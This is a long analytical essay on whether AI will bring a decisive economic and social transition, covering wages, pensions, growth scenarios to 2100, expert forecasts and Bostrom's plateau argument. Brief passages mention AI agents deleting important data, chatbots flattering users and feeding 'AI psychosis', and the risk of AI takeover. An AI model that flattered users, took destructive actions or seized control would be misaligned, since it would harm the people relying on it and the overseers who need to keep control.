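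For now, unreliability protects these jobs. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability catches up, firms will lose their selfish reason to keep people in charge. Second Thoughts concludes that the forecast depends partly on people choosing to resist the temptation to hand over control. Narayanan agrees that keeping people in control will take politics, and regards a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people as dystopian even if the systems are well behaved.

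### Pay, ownership and the AI companies

Autor and Thompson warn in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that an end to labour scarcity would threaten social organisation, income distribution and democratic stability. In a settled world labour stays scarce, so most people could still live on their wages.

Workers' share of total income would depend on which tasks machines never take over. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, workers eventually receive all income if a fixed set of tasks always needs people, about two thirds if the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and nothing only if every task is automated. The tasks that hold back growth because they still need people therefore also protect workers' income.

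But capital in this model means machines, which get cheaper. As Conversable Economist points out, AI cannot create more land or natural resources, so landowners might take a growing share of income even if machine owners did not. A few workers could also earn most of the wages. In *Automation, AI & Work*, Tyson and Zysman expect enough jobs but too few good ones, with stagnant pay for low- and middle-skilled workers.

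AI companies might be smaller than their investors hope. Computers account for only a small share of business income, and Benjamin Jones notes that households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computing. AI could likewise become indispensable and cheap.

Getting there would be painful for shareholders. Suppose a company pays out all its profits and its investors want a return of 8% a year. If they expect profits to grow by 30% a year for five years and by 2% after that, they will pay about 52 times current profits. If they expect 2% growth from the start, they will pay 17 times. A company whose rapid growth ended unexpectedly would lose about two thirds of its value. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Narayanan and Kapoor regard bubbles and powerful monopolies as normal results of a new technology. The AI companies that survived could have more influence than their revenue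 alone would give them, because hospitals, courts and ministries would depend on their systems. Governments would probably eventually regulate them much as they regulate electricity suppliers.

### Care, pensions and taxes

Because of the Baumol effect, work that needs people would take up more of every budget. Suppose care, health and education take a third of spending today, productivity elsewhere grows two percentage points a year faster, and the elasticity of substitution is one half. By 2100 these services would take just over half of spending. Where governments pay for them, taxes would have to rise or families would have to pay more themselves.

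Ageing also makes pensions more expensive for workers. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65, dies at 85 and draws a pension of half the average wage, funded by a tax on workers' pay. If the population grows by 1% a year, there are 3.1 workers per pensioner and the tax is 16%. If it shrinks by 1% a year, there are 1.6 and the tax is 31%. Moving from growth to decline cuts take-home pay by 17%. Wage growth of 2% a year would make up for that in 10 years, but growth of 0.5% a year would take 38.

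Governments could save money by linking pensions to prices instead of wages. If wages grew 2% a year faster than prices, a pension that began at half the average wage would fall to a third of the average wage after 20 years. But pensioners would be a large part of the electorate and could vote against this.

Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than economic growth. Longer lives would also strain the pension system. In a population of constant size, ten more years of retirement would raise the pension tax from 22% to 33%. Working until 72 would bring it back to 22%, and people in good health might accept that.

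### Three versions of 2100

Growth would affect how bitter the arguments over pensions and pay became. The fourth column below assumes that owners' share of total income rises from 35% to 45% over 30 years. The last column assumes that the economy loses a tenth of its output and then resumes its old growth rate without catching up.

| Annual growth per head | Output per head in 2100 | Gain over 30 years | Workers' gain if owners' share rises | Years to regain a 10% loss |
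|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 times today's | 81% | 53% | 5 |
| 1% | 2.1 times | 35% | 14% | 11 |
| 0.5% | 1.4 times | 16% | −2% | 21 |

If growth stayed at 2%, AI would have replaced electricity and computers as the source of growth without raising the rate. Charles Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, because people have to run faster and faster to keep growth at 2%, and AI could help them do it. The slow simulation by Jones and Tonetti stays close to 2% growth for the next few decades. People in 2100 would have plenty of everything machines can make and would compete for the rest, such as well-placed homes and the attention of a human doctor or teacher. Governments could settle many disputes by giving everyone a share of the growth.

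The 1% version resembles recent American experience. *Fully Grown* (Vollrath 2021) puts US growth per head at 2.25% a year in the twentieth century and 1.00% so far in the twenty-first, and attributes most of the slowdown to demography and the shift from goods to services. According to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*, Vollrath expects new technology to speed up that shift by making goods even cheaper, and the demographic drag to last several more decades.

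But ageing alone could not keep growth at 1% until 2100. It slows growth per head only while the share of people who work is falling, and that share stops falling once a population settles into steady decline. Vollrath estimates that the shift to services has taken only 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points off growth since the mid-twentieth century, so research would have to slow down as well. The main political disputes in this version would probably be over the retirement age, immigration and the cost of care.

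Growth would average about 0.5% a year if AI gave research no lasting help and the number of researchers stopped rising. With a difficulty parameter of 3 and technology growing by 1% a year at the start, technology would reach 1.5 times today's level by 2100, or 1.4 times if the number of researchers fell by 0.5% a year. Growth would gradually fall to 0.3% or less by the end of the century. People's lives would look much like their parents', and inheritance would matter more because wages would grow more slowly relative to savings. Savings that earn 3% a year double relative to wages in 28 years if wages grow by 0.5% a year, but take 71 years if wages grow by 2%. The difference between these two cases would be smaller if returns fell along with growth.

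### Success or zero-sum conflict

Slow growth can result from things going well. Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, traces the American slowdown to higher living standards, women's careers, better contraception and factories so efficient that people had money left for services. He says a country could get growth back to 4% by destroying half of its goods and rebuilding them, or by rolling back women's rights and waiting 20 years for a baby boom to reach the labour market, but he assumes that nobody would want either. The argument fits the 1% version well but the 0.5% version less well, because people did not choose to run short of new ideas.

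Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, takes the opposite view, arguing that growth encourages tolerance, democracy and generosity to the poor, and that stagnation discourages them. A reviewer for Equitable Growth, summarizing the argument, compares modern society to a bicycle, which is stable only while its wheels are turning. According to a critical review from FEE, a free-market foundation, the mechanism is that people who feel secure think change can benefit everyone, but when their incomes stagnate, they assume that others are getting ahead at their expense.

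A post on the economics site Econlib describes how zero-sum thinking could reinforce itself by leading to bad economic policies, which weaken the economy and produce more zero-sum thinking. The post cites *Financial Times* data showing that people who grew up amid growth and upward mobility are more likely to believe that everyone can gain. This correlation may reflect other differences between these people and those who grew up without such growth and mobility.

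Distribution may matter as much as the growth rate. In the table, workers gain 16% over 30 years in the slowest economy if shares of income stay the same, and only 14% in one that grows twice as fast while owners increase their share. If Friedman is right that people mainly want to feel they are getting ahead, a slow economy that shares its gains might be as peaceful as a faster one that doesn't. But in the slow economy, any group that increased its share quickly would make others poorer.

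### What "stable" would mean

An economy is stable in the strict sense if it returns to its old path after a shock, instead of growing at the old rate from a lower starting point. In the United States, income fell far below its 2% trend during the Great Depression and then climbed back to it. Such recoveries are possible because knowledge usually survives a slump or a war, and replacing lost machines and buildings pays well.

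Favourable shocks tend to fade too. A burst of discoveries uses up the easier ideas, and weak links limit the gain from anything that suddenly becomes cheap. Firms that automate too much may also retreat. Narayanan says many companies that rushed to automate with AI agents are now recognising the limits and the legal risks, for example when an agent deletes important data.

Other changes have no such corrective. Nothing automatically raises fertility once it has fallen, or research effort when ideas get harder to find. The long record of 2% growth is weak evidence of stability because sustaining it took ever more researchers. A hospital whose staff had never learned to work without AI could not easily go back to human judgement after a failure. The spiral that Econlib describes would make a slump worse. Such an economy could probably recover from a financial crisis, but a breakthrough in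 AI might end it permanently, since nobody could undo the invention.

### Harms that need no superintelligence

Charles Jones worries about someone using AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that shows no symptoms for three months. He argues that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. A plateau would not remove this danger, because more people could run an AI of any given ability as chips got cheaper, but defenders would have longer to prepare. Jones thinks it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US output, on AI safety.

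Accidents would continue wherever people trusted a system that had done well in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own trials, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Some harms would also be unexpected. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or "AI psychosis", which Narayanan and Kapoor link to chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

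AI doesn't have to be reliable to be used for surveillance. A system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would flag about 500,000 in a country of 50 million. Hospitals still need radiologists because AI makes mistakes, and they can follow up a false alarm with further tests. But a government trying to frighten its opponents might not care who was innocent, so the same kind of mistakes would do little to protect dissidents.

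In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan advises people to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence. Many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments, which he thinks would make society less resilient. He would rather protect a free press and fair labour markets. Much the same technology could lead to Futurama or to AI-Dystopia, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether such institutions survived. Slow change would leave decades for legislators to strengthen them and for others to weaken them.

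## How likely is such a world?

Hardly anyone has asked forecasters directly whether AI will bring a decisive transition. Researchers have instead asked them when AI will match human abilities, how fast the economy will grow and how much society will change. A forecaster's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others, since someone could consistently expect both human-level AI by 2050 and growth of 2% a year if bottlenecks outside the laboratory hold AI back.

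### The forecasts

The most regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly poll of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave. In that wave, AGI meant a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The next wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), dealt with harms such as losses from cybercrime.

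*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

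The latest published results from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers are from 2023, when 2,778 people took part. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied that results from 2024 should be out soon. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people that included a question on whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

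Two forecasting sites have questions about Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is a play-money market that its moderators will settle in 2150.

Some prominent researchers made much bolder forecasts in late 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told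 a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

| Who and when | Question | Horizon | Answer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will most panellists agree that AGI exists? | 2100 | 80%; if so, median year 2050 | Capability |
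| The same experts | What will AI's impact be comparable to? | 2040 | Electricity 35%, agriculture 24%, the rise of humans 11% | Social change |
| Economists, 2025–26 (Karger and colleagues) | Which scenario best matches AI's abilities? | 2030 | Slow 39%, moderate 47%, rapid 14% | Capability |
| The same economists | How fast will US GDP grow? | 2045–49 | 2.5% a year; 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | Growth |
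| AI researchers, 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Open | 50% by 2047 | Capability |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | Open | 50% by 2116 | Capability |
| AAAI, 2025 | Will scaling up current methods produce AGI? | None | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | Capability |
| Davidson, 2021 | Will the world economy grow by 30% a year? | 2100 | Plausible | Growth |
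| Metaculus, October 2025 | Which of the five worlds? | 2050 | Futurama 30%, AI-Dystopia 26%, Singularia 18% | Social change |
| Manifold, December 2025 | Which of the five worlds? | 2150 | Singularia 38%, Futurama 36%, AI-Fizzle 10%, AI-Dystopia 9%, Paperclipalypse 7% | Social change |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% | Capability |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | Expected | Capability |
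| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | Control |

Narayanan and Kapoor are missing from the table because they describe what they consider the median outcome without putting a probability on it. In the July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said their framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He did not say how likely that discontinuity is. On the other side of the debate, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, according to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

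### How far to trust the capability forecasts

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for any occupation. The resulting dates are 69 years apart, although the questions are nearly the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to framing. If so, neither date deserves much weight by itself.

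An early LEAP result has a different problem, which is that it presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match. An expert certain that 28% would choose slow progress and 72% moderate progress would have answered "28%" for slow progress, despite being sure that it would not be the most common choice. The institute also agreed to make clear that the scenarios were only the closest matches, since reality may not fully fit any of them.

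The forecasters' record is a better guide than the wording, and they have mostly been too cautious about AI capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30%. OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, ten months after the report came out. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant about 6% for the first year.

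Software forecasts followed the same pattern. In spring 2026, LEAP experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3.4 hours. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours, and before it closed three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked an earlier contest's forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress.

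The record is mixed, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of benchmark scores were close, and that people who expected AGI soon did about as well as people who expected it late. But a good forecast of next year's scores is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

The AAAI result is the weakest evidence for a plateau, because it concerns only one method and gives no date. A respondent could expect scaling to fail and still expect a new method to produce AGI in 2032. Companies have also changed their methods since the survey, putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning.

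The LEAP experts' median answers put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with half of that chance falling before 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The panel's record suggests that these dates are somewhat late, though experts who underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics are not necessarily underestimating how soon AI will be able to do a manager's job.

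### Very capable AI and ordinary growth

Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all expect US growth of 2.4–2.5% a year up to 2030. For the late 2040s, median forecasts range from 2.5% among economists to 3.0% among AI experts. In the rapid scenario, the median rises to 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts. The median economist sees an 80% chance that growth in that scenario would be between 1.0% and 7.0%, while the AI experts' range is 2.3% to 9.3%.

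The expected consequences are modest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from about 62% now, and they attribute about half of the fall to AI. In these forecasts, most people who want jobs still have them, even after AI has overtaken people at most tasks.

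Karger and colleagues found in this survey that experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how capable it will become. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their estimate that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts comes from differences between the scenarios, while the rest comes from people who expect different results from the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had earlier argued the opposite, that experts mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

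The economists' forecast of 3.5% annual growth in the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with that scenario's description. At that rate, output doubles in 20 years. In the simple weak-link example with an elasticity of one half, automating 90% of tasks eventually raises output a hundredfold, and reaching that level in 20 years would require growth of 26% a year. So the economists must expect either that firms will leave most of AI's abilities unused for two decades or that people will keep far more than a tenth of tasks. Either is possible. Some of the economists cited the decades that electrification took, and others cited the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

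Respondents may also have had trouble taking the scenario seriously, since they gave it only a 14% chance. About 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less cited than those invited. Weighting by experience and region hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for opinions that made someone more likely to take part.

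AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, but still far below 30%. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, but only if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

There is some evidence that technology is easier to forecast than its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published an essay predicting the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects went in the wrong direction overall, which Kokotajlo conceded. This counts equally against confident forecasts of upheaval and of calm.

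### Building an estimate

A probability for a world without a decisive transition needs a date. Take 2050. Either AI will fall short of being able to do nearly all valuable work by then, or it will get there and something else will have to prevent the transition:

P(no transition) = P(stall) + P(no stall) × P(bottlenecks hold)

"Stall" here includes progress that continues too slowly to arrive by 2050. "Bottlenecks" include slow adoption, weak links, laws and deliberate restraint. The last term is the chance that these bottlenecks hold if AI does not stall.

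The next table shows the formula's results for two illustrative sets of inputs, neither of which is a published forecast. The cautious set uses a 60% chance of a stall, which the LEAP medians imply, and an 80% chance that bottlenecks hold. The bullish set uses 10% and 20% respectively. A forecast from the AI Futures Project might lead someone to the bullish view of a stall. Brendan Halstead gives an 80% chance there that by 2035 an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group calls such an AI an "automated coder".

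| Chance of no decisive transition by 2050 | Bottlenecks hold: 80% | Bottlenecks hold: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Stall: 60% | 92% (cautious) | 68% |
| Stall: 10% | 82% | 28% (bullish) |

If the cautious forecaster becomes convinced that AI will almost certainly not stall, their estimate of the chance of no decisive transition falls only from 92% to 82%, because in their view bottlenecks would probably prevent one anyway. For someone who doubts the bottlenecks, the same change of mind lowers the estimate from 68% to 28%. News about capabilities therefore matters mainly to people who already think the rest of society will not slow AI down much, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor can see a year of record scores and barely change their forecast.

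The two inputs aren't independent. Bottlenecks have to hold for 20 years if AI can do nearly all valuable work in 2030, but for only two if it gets there in 2048. Anyone who expects AI to arrive early should therefore give the bottlenecks a lower chance of holding, which makes the combination of 10% and 80% harder to defend than it looks.

An 80% chance that the bottlenecks hold has to cover control as well as work. It might combine a 90% chance that people keep a substantial share of the work with a 90% chance that AI systems do not take control of events by other means (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The economists' growth forecasts are evidence only about the first number. If someone who shared Christiano's worry put the risk of takeover at 30%, the chance that the bottlenecks hold would be 63% (0.9 × 0.7), and the 82% in the table would fall to 67%.

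The five-worlds questions are the closest to a forecast of the whole result. On Metaculus, Futurama and AI-Dystopia together had 56%, and Singularia had 18.3%. AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse shared the remaining 25.5%, and neither can have been above Singularia, so AI-Fizzle had between 7% and 18%. Adding AI-Fizzle to the first two gives 63–75% for worlds in which no machine rules or replaces people by 2050. The equivalent total on Manifold was 55% by 2150. Both totals are probably a little high as estimates of no decisive transition, because AI-Dystopia involves massive job losses and AI might by then be doing nearly all the work. The Manifold figure is also uncertain because, according to the market's description, 2150 is too late for bets made for profit, and the definitions leave it unclear whether a world war that ended AI research would count as a fizzle.

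### What should change the estimate

Growth is the most obvious sign, but the headline figure can mislead. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). Part of this was spending on AI data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI is useful. Output per hour, which rose 2.1% over the year, is less affected by this spending. A five-year average is a better guide than a single quarter. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist sees only a 10% chance that growth will exceed 5.5% a year over 2025–29, so growth above that would show that something was wrong with the standard view of bottlenecks.

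Labour's share of income bears more directly on whether people still do the work. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). Machines taking over tasks faster than those tasks were getting cheap could explain this, but so could high profits in a boom, and the fall is small. A drop of several percentage points within a few years, with output per hour rising quickly, would be much harder to explain without AI.

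The usual measures of AI reliability accept too low a success rate. LEAP experts expect AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expect this by 2028. If such an AI is equally likely to fail in any minute, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 22 minutes. To succeed 99% of the time on a full day's work, it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 180 hours, which is more than a month of a person's working time. A simpler test is whether AI can do a whole job. In May, Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still could not perform any job from 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate". The first clear exception in an ordinary occupation would be better evidence of reliability than another record score.

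A stall would look much less likely if there were good evidence that *r*, the returns to AI software research, was above one.

| Observation | Makes a decisive transition more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | Averages above 5.5% for five years | Stays near 2% after AI can do most jobs |
| Labour's share of income | Falls by several points in a few years as output per hour surges | Holds steady while AI takes over many tasks |
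| Reliability | 99% success on tasks of a day or more | 50% marks keep rising and 99% marks do not |
| *r* | Software doublings speed up with the same chips | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Automated coder | Arrives by 2028 | Still absent in 2035 |

The two best-known camps have also made testable predictions. For example, a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reports Narayanan as saying that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025–26 would significantly change his view. That period is nearly over, and the result is debatable. Agents now do hours of computer work without help, but Epoch AI would still have sent back every piece of office work in its tests.

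AI 2027 regularly grades its own scenario. Its mid-2026 assessment put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and acknowledged several misses. China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority, AI companies were less secure than predicted, and a survey measure of public interest in AI had not moved. Except on security, the technical predictions have again held up better than the social and political ones.

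Their dates have moved both later and earlier. When they published AI 2027, the three who later wrote the joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025, according to Asterisk, the medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and later updates have moved the group's dates earlier again. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out laws, pauses and wars. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a looser claim, to which the group can more easily be held, that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, or by about 2035.

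The joint essay is of limited use for testing the camps against each other because it mostly lists what they agree on. Both thought AI might match expert humans by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the leading companies' 2025 reports, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3 too. By November 2026 the best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard set-up had already reached 79%. Both camps expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and the world would look basically as it did in 2025, so an ordinary-looking 2028 would favour neither side. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by then, but within a year this had proved wrong, at least in mathematics.

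The automated coder would separate the camps sooner. Halstead gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. Suppose a sceptic gives it 10%, and an onlooker thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If it arrives by then, the onlooker should give Halstead's view a probability of 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If it doesn't, the probability should fall to 31% (0.4 ÷ 1.3), so its arrival would be the more informative result. Narayanan and Kapoor would not regard an automated coder as a refutation, because they expect software engineers to keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. They would look at whether companies with such a system laid off their engineers, and whether hospitals, banks and ministries then did the same with their own staff.

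## Could it last for centuries?

Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 don't cover what happens afterwards. A world without a decisive AI transition by then might stay that way for centuries, or the transition might just come later. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the fullest argument that it would just come later. The paper is about technology in general and treats AI as one route among several.

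### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-term prospects into four families. In extinction, people die out and leave no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology levels off for good, near or somewhat above its present level. In posthumanity, technology or wealth radically changes the human condition.

A society counts as posthuman if it meets any one of several conditions, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. The definition doesn't require human bodies to change or the transition to be fast. Superintelligence would probably bring about one of these conditions, but centuries of ordinary medicine and engineering might too.

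Bostrom also proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way you pour decides where the piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. The conjecture has no timescale, and it could be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did.

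### Stopping now or stopping later

Bostrom considers a plateau at the present level implausible because it would require humanity to have reached its final condition during a period of unusually fast change. If growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 than when he wrote, and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Those figures assume growth of more than 4% a year. At 3%, the average since 1900, the world would be about 3.6 times richer by 2050 and 16 times richer by 2100, which is still far from stasis. He asks people who doubt that a particular technology will arrive whether they mean that it will never arrive, or only that it won't arrive within 50, 200 or 10,000 years.

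A plateau somewhat above the present level avoids this objection but still needs a cause. Bostrom examines three.

Physical law is an unlikely one, since it appears to permit posthuman societies and the technologies they would need.

Difficulty is a better candidate for a permanent barrier, but a long series of feasible steps would only cause delay. Difficulty would block progress permanently only if every route depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could not build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. It would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, and in AI, trial and error has worked very well so far. Work in which a single rare failure is disastrous comes closest to Bostrom's barrier, because people can't let such failures happen in order to learn from them.

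Finally, people might choose to stop. They would have to give up large rewards and enforce the decision in every country and against every underground group for tens of thousands of years. If they relied on mind control or total surveillance, those methods might change the human condition so much that it would count as posthuman.

These objections are much stronger against a permanent plateau than against one that lasts 300 years. A long series of difficult steps could easily take three centuries, and a ban would have to last through only a few generations of politicians.

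### The odds of staying on a plateau

Bostrom thinks that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow band between its present condition and a posthuman one. If there is some chance of leaving the band every year, those chances accumulate. The hazard rate is the chance of leaving in a given year if civilisation has not already left. With a constant hazard rate *h*, a plateau lasts *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. The table gives results for two constant rates and two falling ones.

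| Chance of a transition each year | Plateau survives 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% at first, 0.5% after 100 years, 0.25% after 300, and so on | 50% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| 1% at first, then 1% lower each year than the year before | 53% | 39% | 37% | 37% |

Bostrom allows one exception. A pattern can last forever if the yearly chance of breaking it falls towards zero fast enough, as it does in the last row. It falls too slowly in the third row, where the yearly chances still add up without limit. In the last row, they add up to no more than a constant 1% chance would over 100 years, so the plateau is as likely to last forever as one with a constant 1% chance is to last a century. Bostrom makes this point about recurrent collapse, but he says plateaus are similar and may have "a bit more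 staying power", because a very stable political system could produce complete stasis.

Nobody knows the real chance of AGI arriving in a given year, but the LEAP experts' median answers correspond to about 2%. If that rate stayed constant, a plateau short of AGI would have only a 0.2% chance of lasting 300 years.

But the longer the plateau lasts, the lower a forecaster's estimate of the annual chance that it ends should be. Suppose they start out thinking that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The plateau would have a 5% chance of lasting 300 years at the higher rate and a 74% chance at the lower one, so they should give it a 39% chance overall. If it does last that long, they should be 94% confident that the lower rate was correct. They should therefore expect it to continue for longer than they would have predicted at the start.

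Bostrom notes that earlier predictions had slipped by about a year each year. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine of superhuman intelligence before 2000. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected one before 2023, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a technological singularity by 2045. Good's and Vinge's dates have passed, which is a reason to distrust confident dates. But it is little evidence that predictions will keep slipping at the same rate, since AI can do far more in 2026 than when any of the three made his prediction.

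### Slow growth does not stay slow change

A world can avoid a sharp break and still not be on a plateau. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 380 times larger after 300 years. Even at 0.5% a year, it is 4.5 times larger after 300 years and almost 150 times larger after 1,000. Bostrom describes an abrupt path and a gradual path that both reach posthumanity.

If change is gradual, there might never be a decisive AI transition, because no period of a few decades would stand out from the rest. People could hand over one kind of work after another to AI for centuries and end up in a world that nobody alive today would recognise. Bostrom's argument therefore counts against permanent stasis but not against gradual transformation.

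But even gradual growth has to end. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Energy would limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500.

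He expects today's growth rate to give way to stagnation, collapse, or explosive growth. Explosive growth would be brief by comparison, since an economy that doubled every year would reach the atomic limit in about 250 years.

One objection is that value doesn't have to come from matter. People may pay more for a better song without using more atoms. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, raises this objection against a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill, and doesn't see why the value added per atom could not keep rising. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is possible in theory but tries to show how much value it would take. If every atom in the galaxy became a person, and each second of that person's year was worth as much as the world now produces in a year, 2% growth would still reach that level in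 roughly 9,000 years, and would then have to continue. He thinks an economy that valuable would require redesigning human experience, so it would hardly count as business as usual.

Slower growth would postpone the limit. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2% annual growth is too fast to last for 8,200 years but stresses that small changes in the rate matter a lot over long periods. At 1% a year, the economy would take about 16,000 years to reach the same size. More territory would help much less, since a second galaxy as large as ours would allow only one more doubling, or 35 years of growth at 2%.

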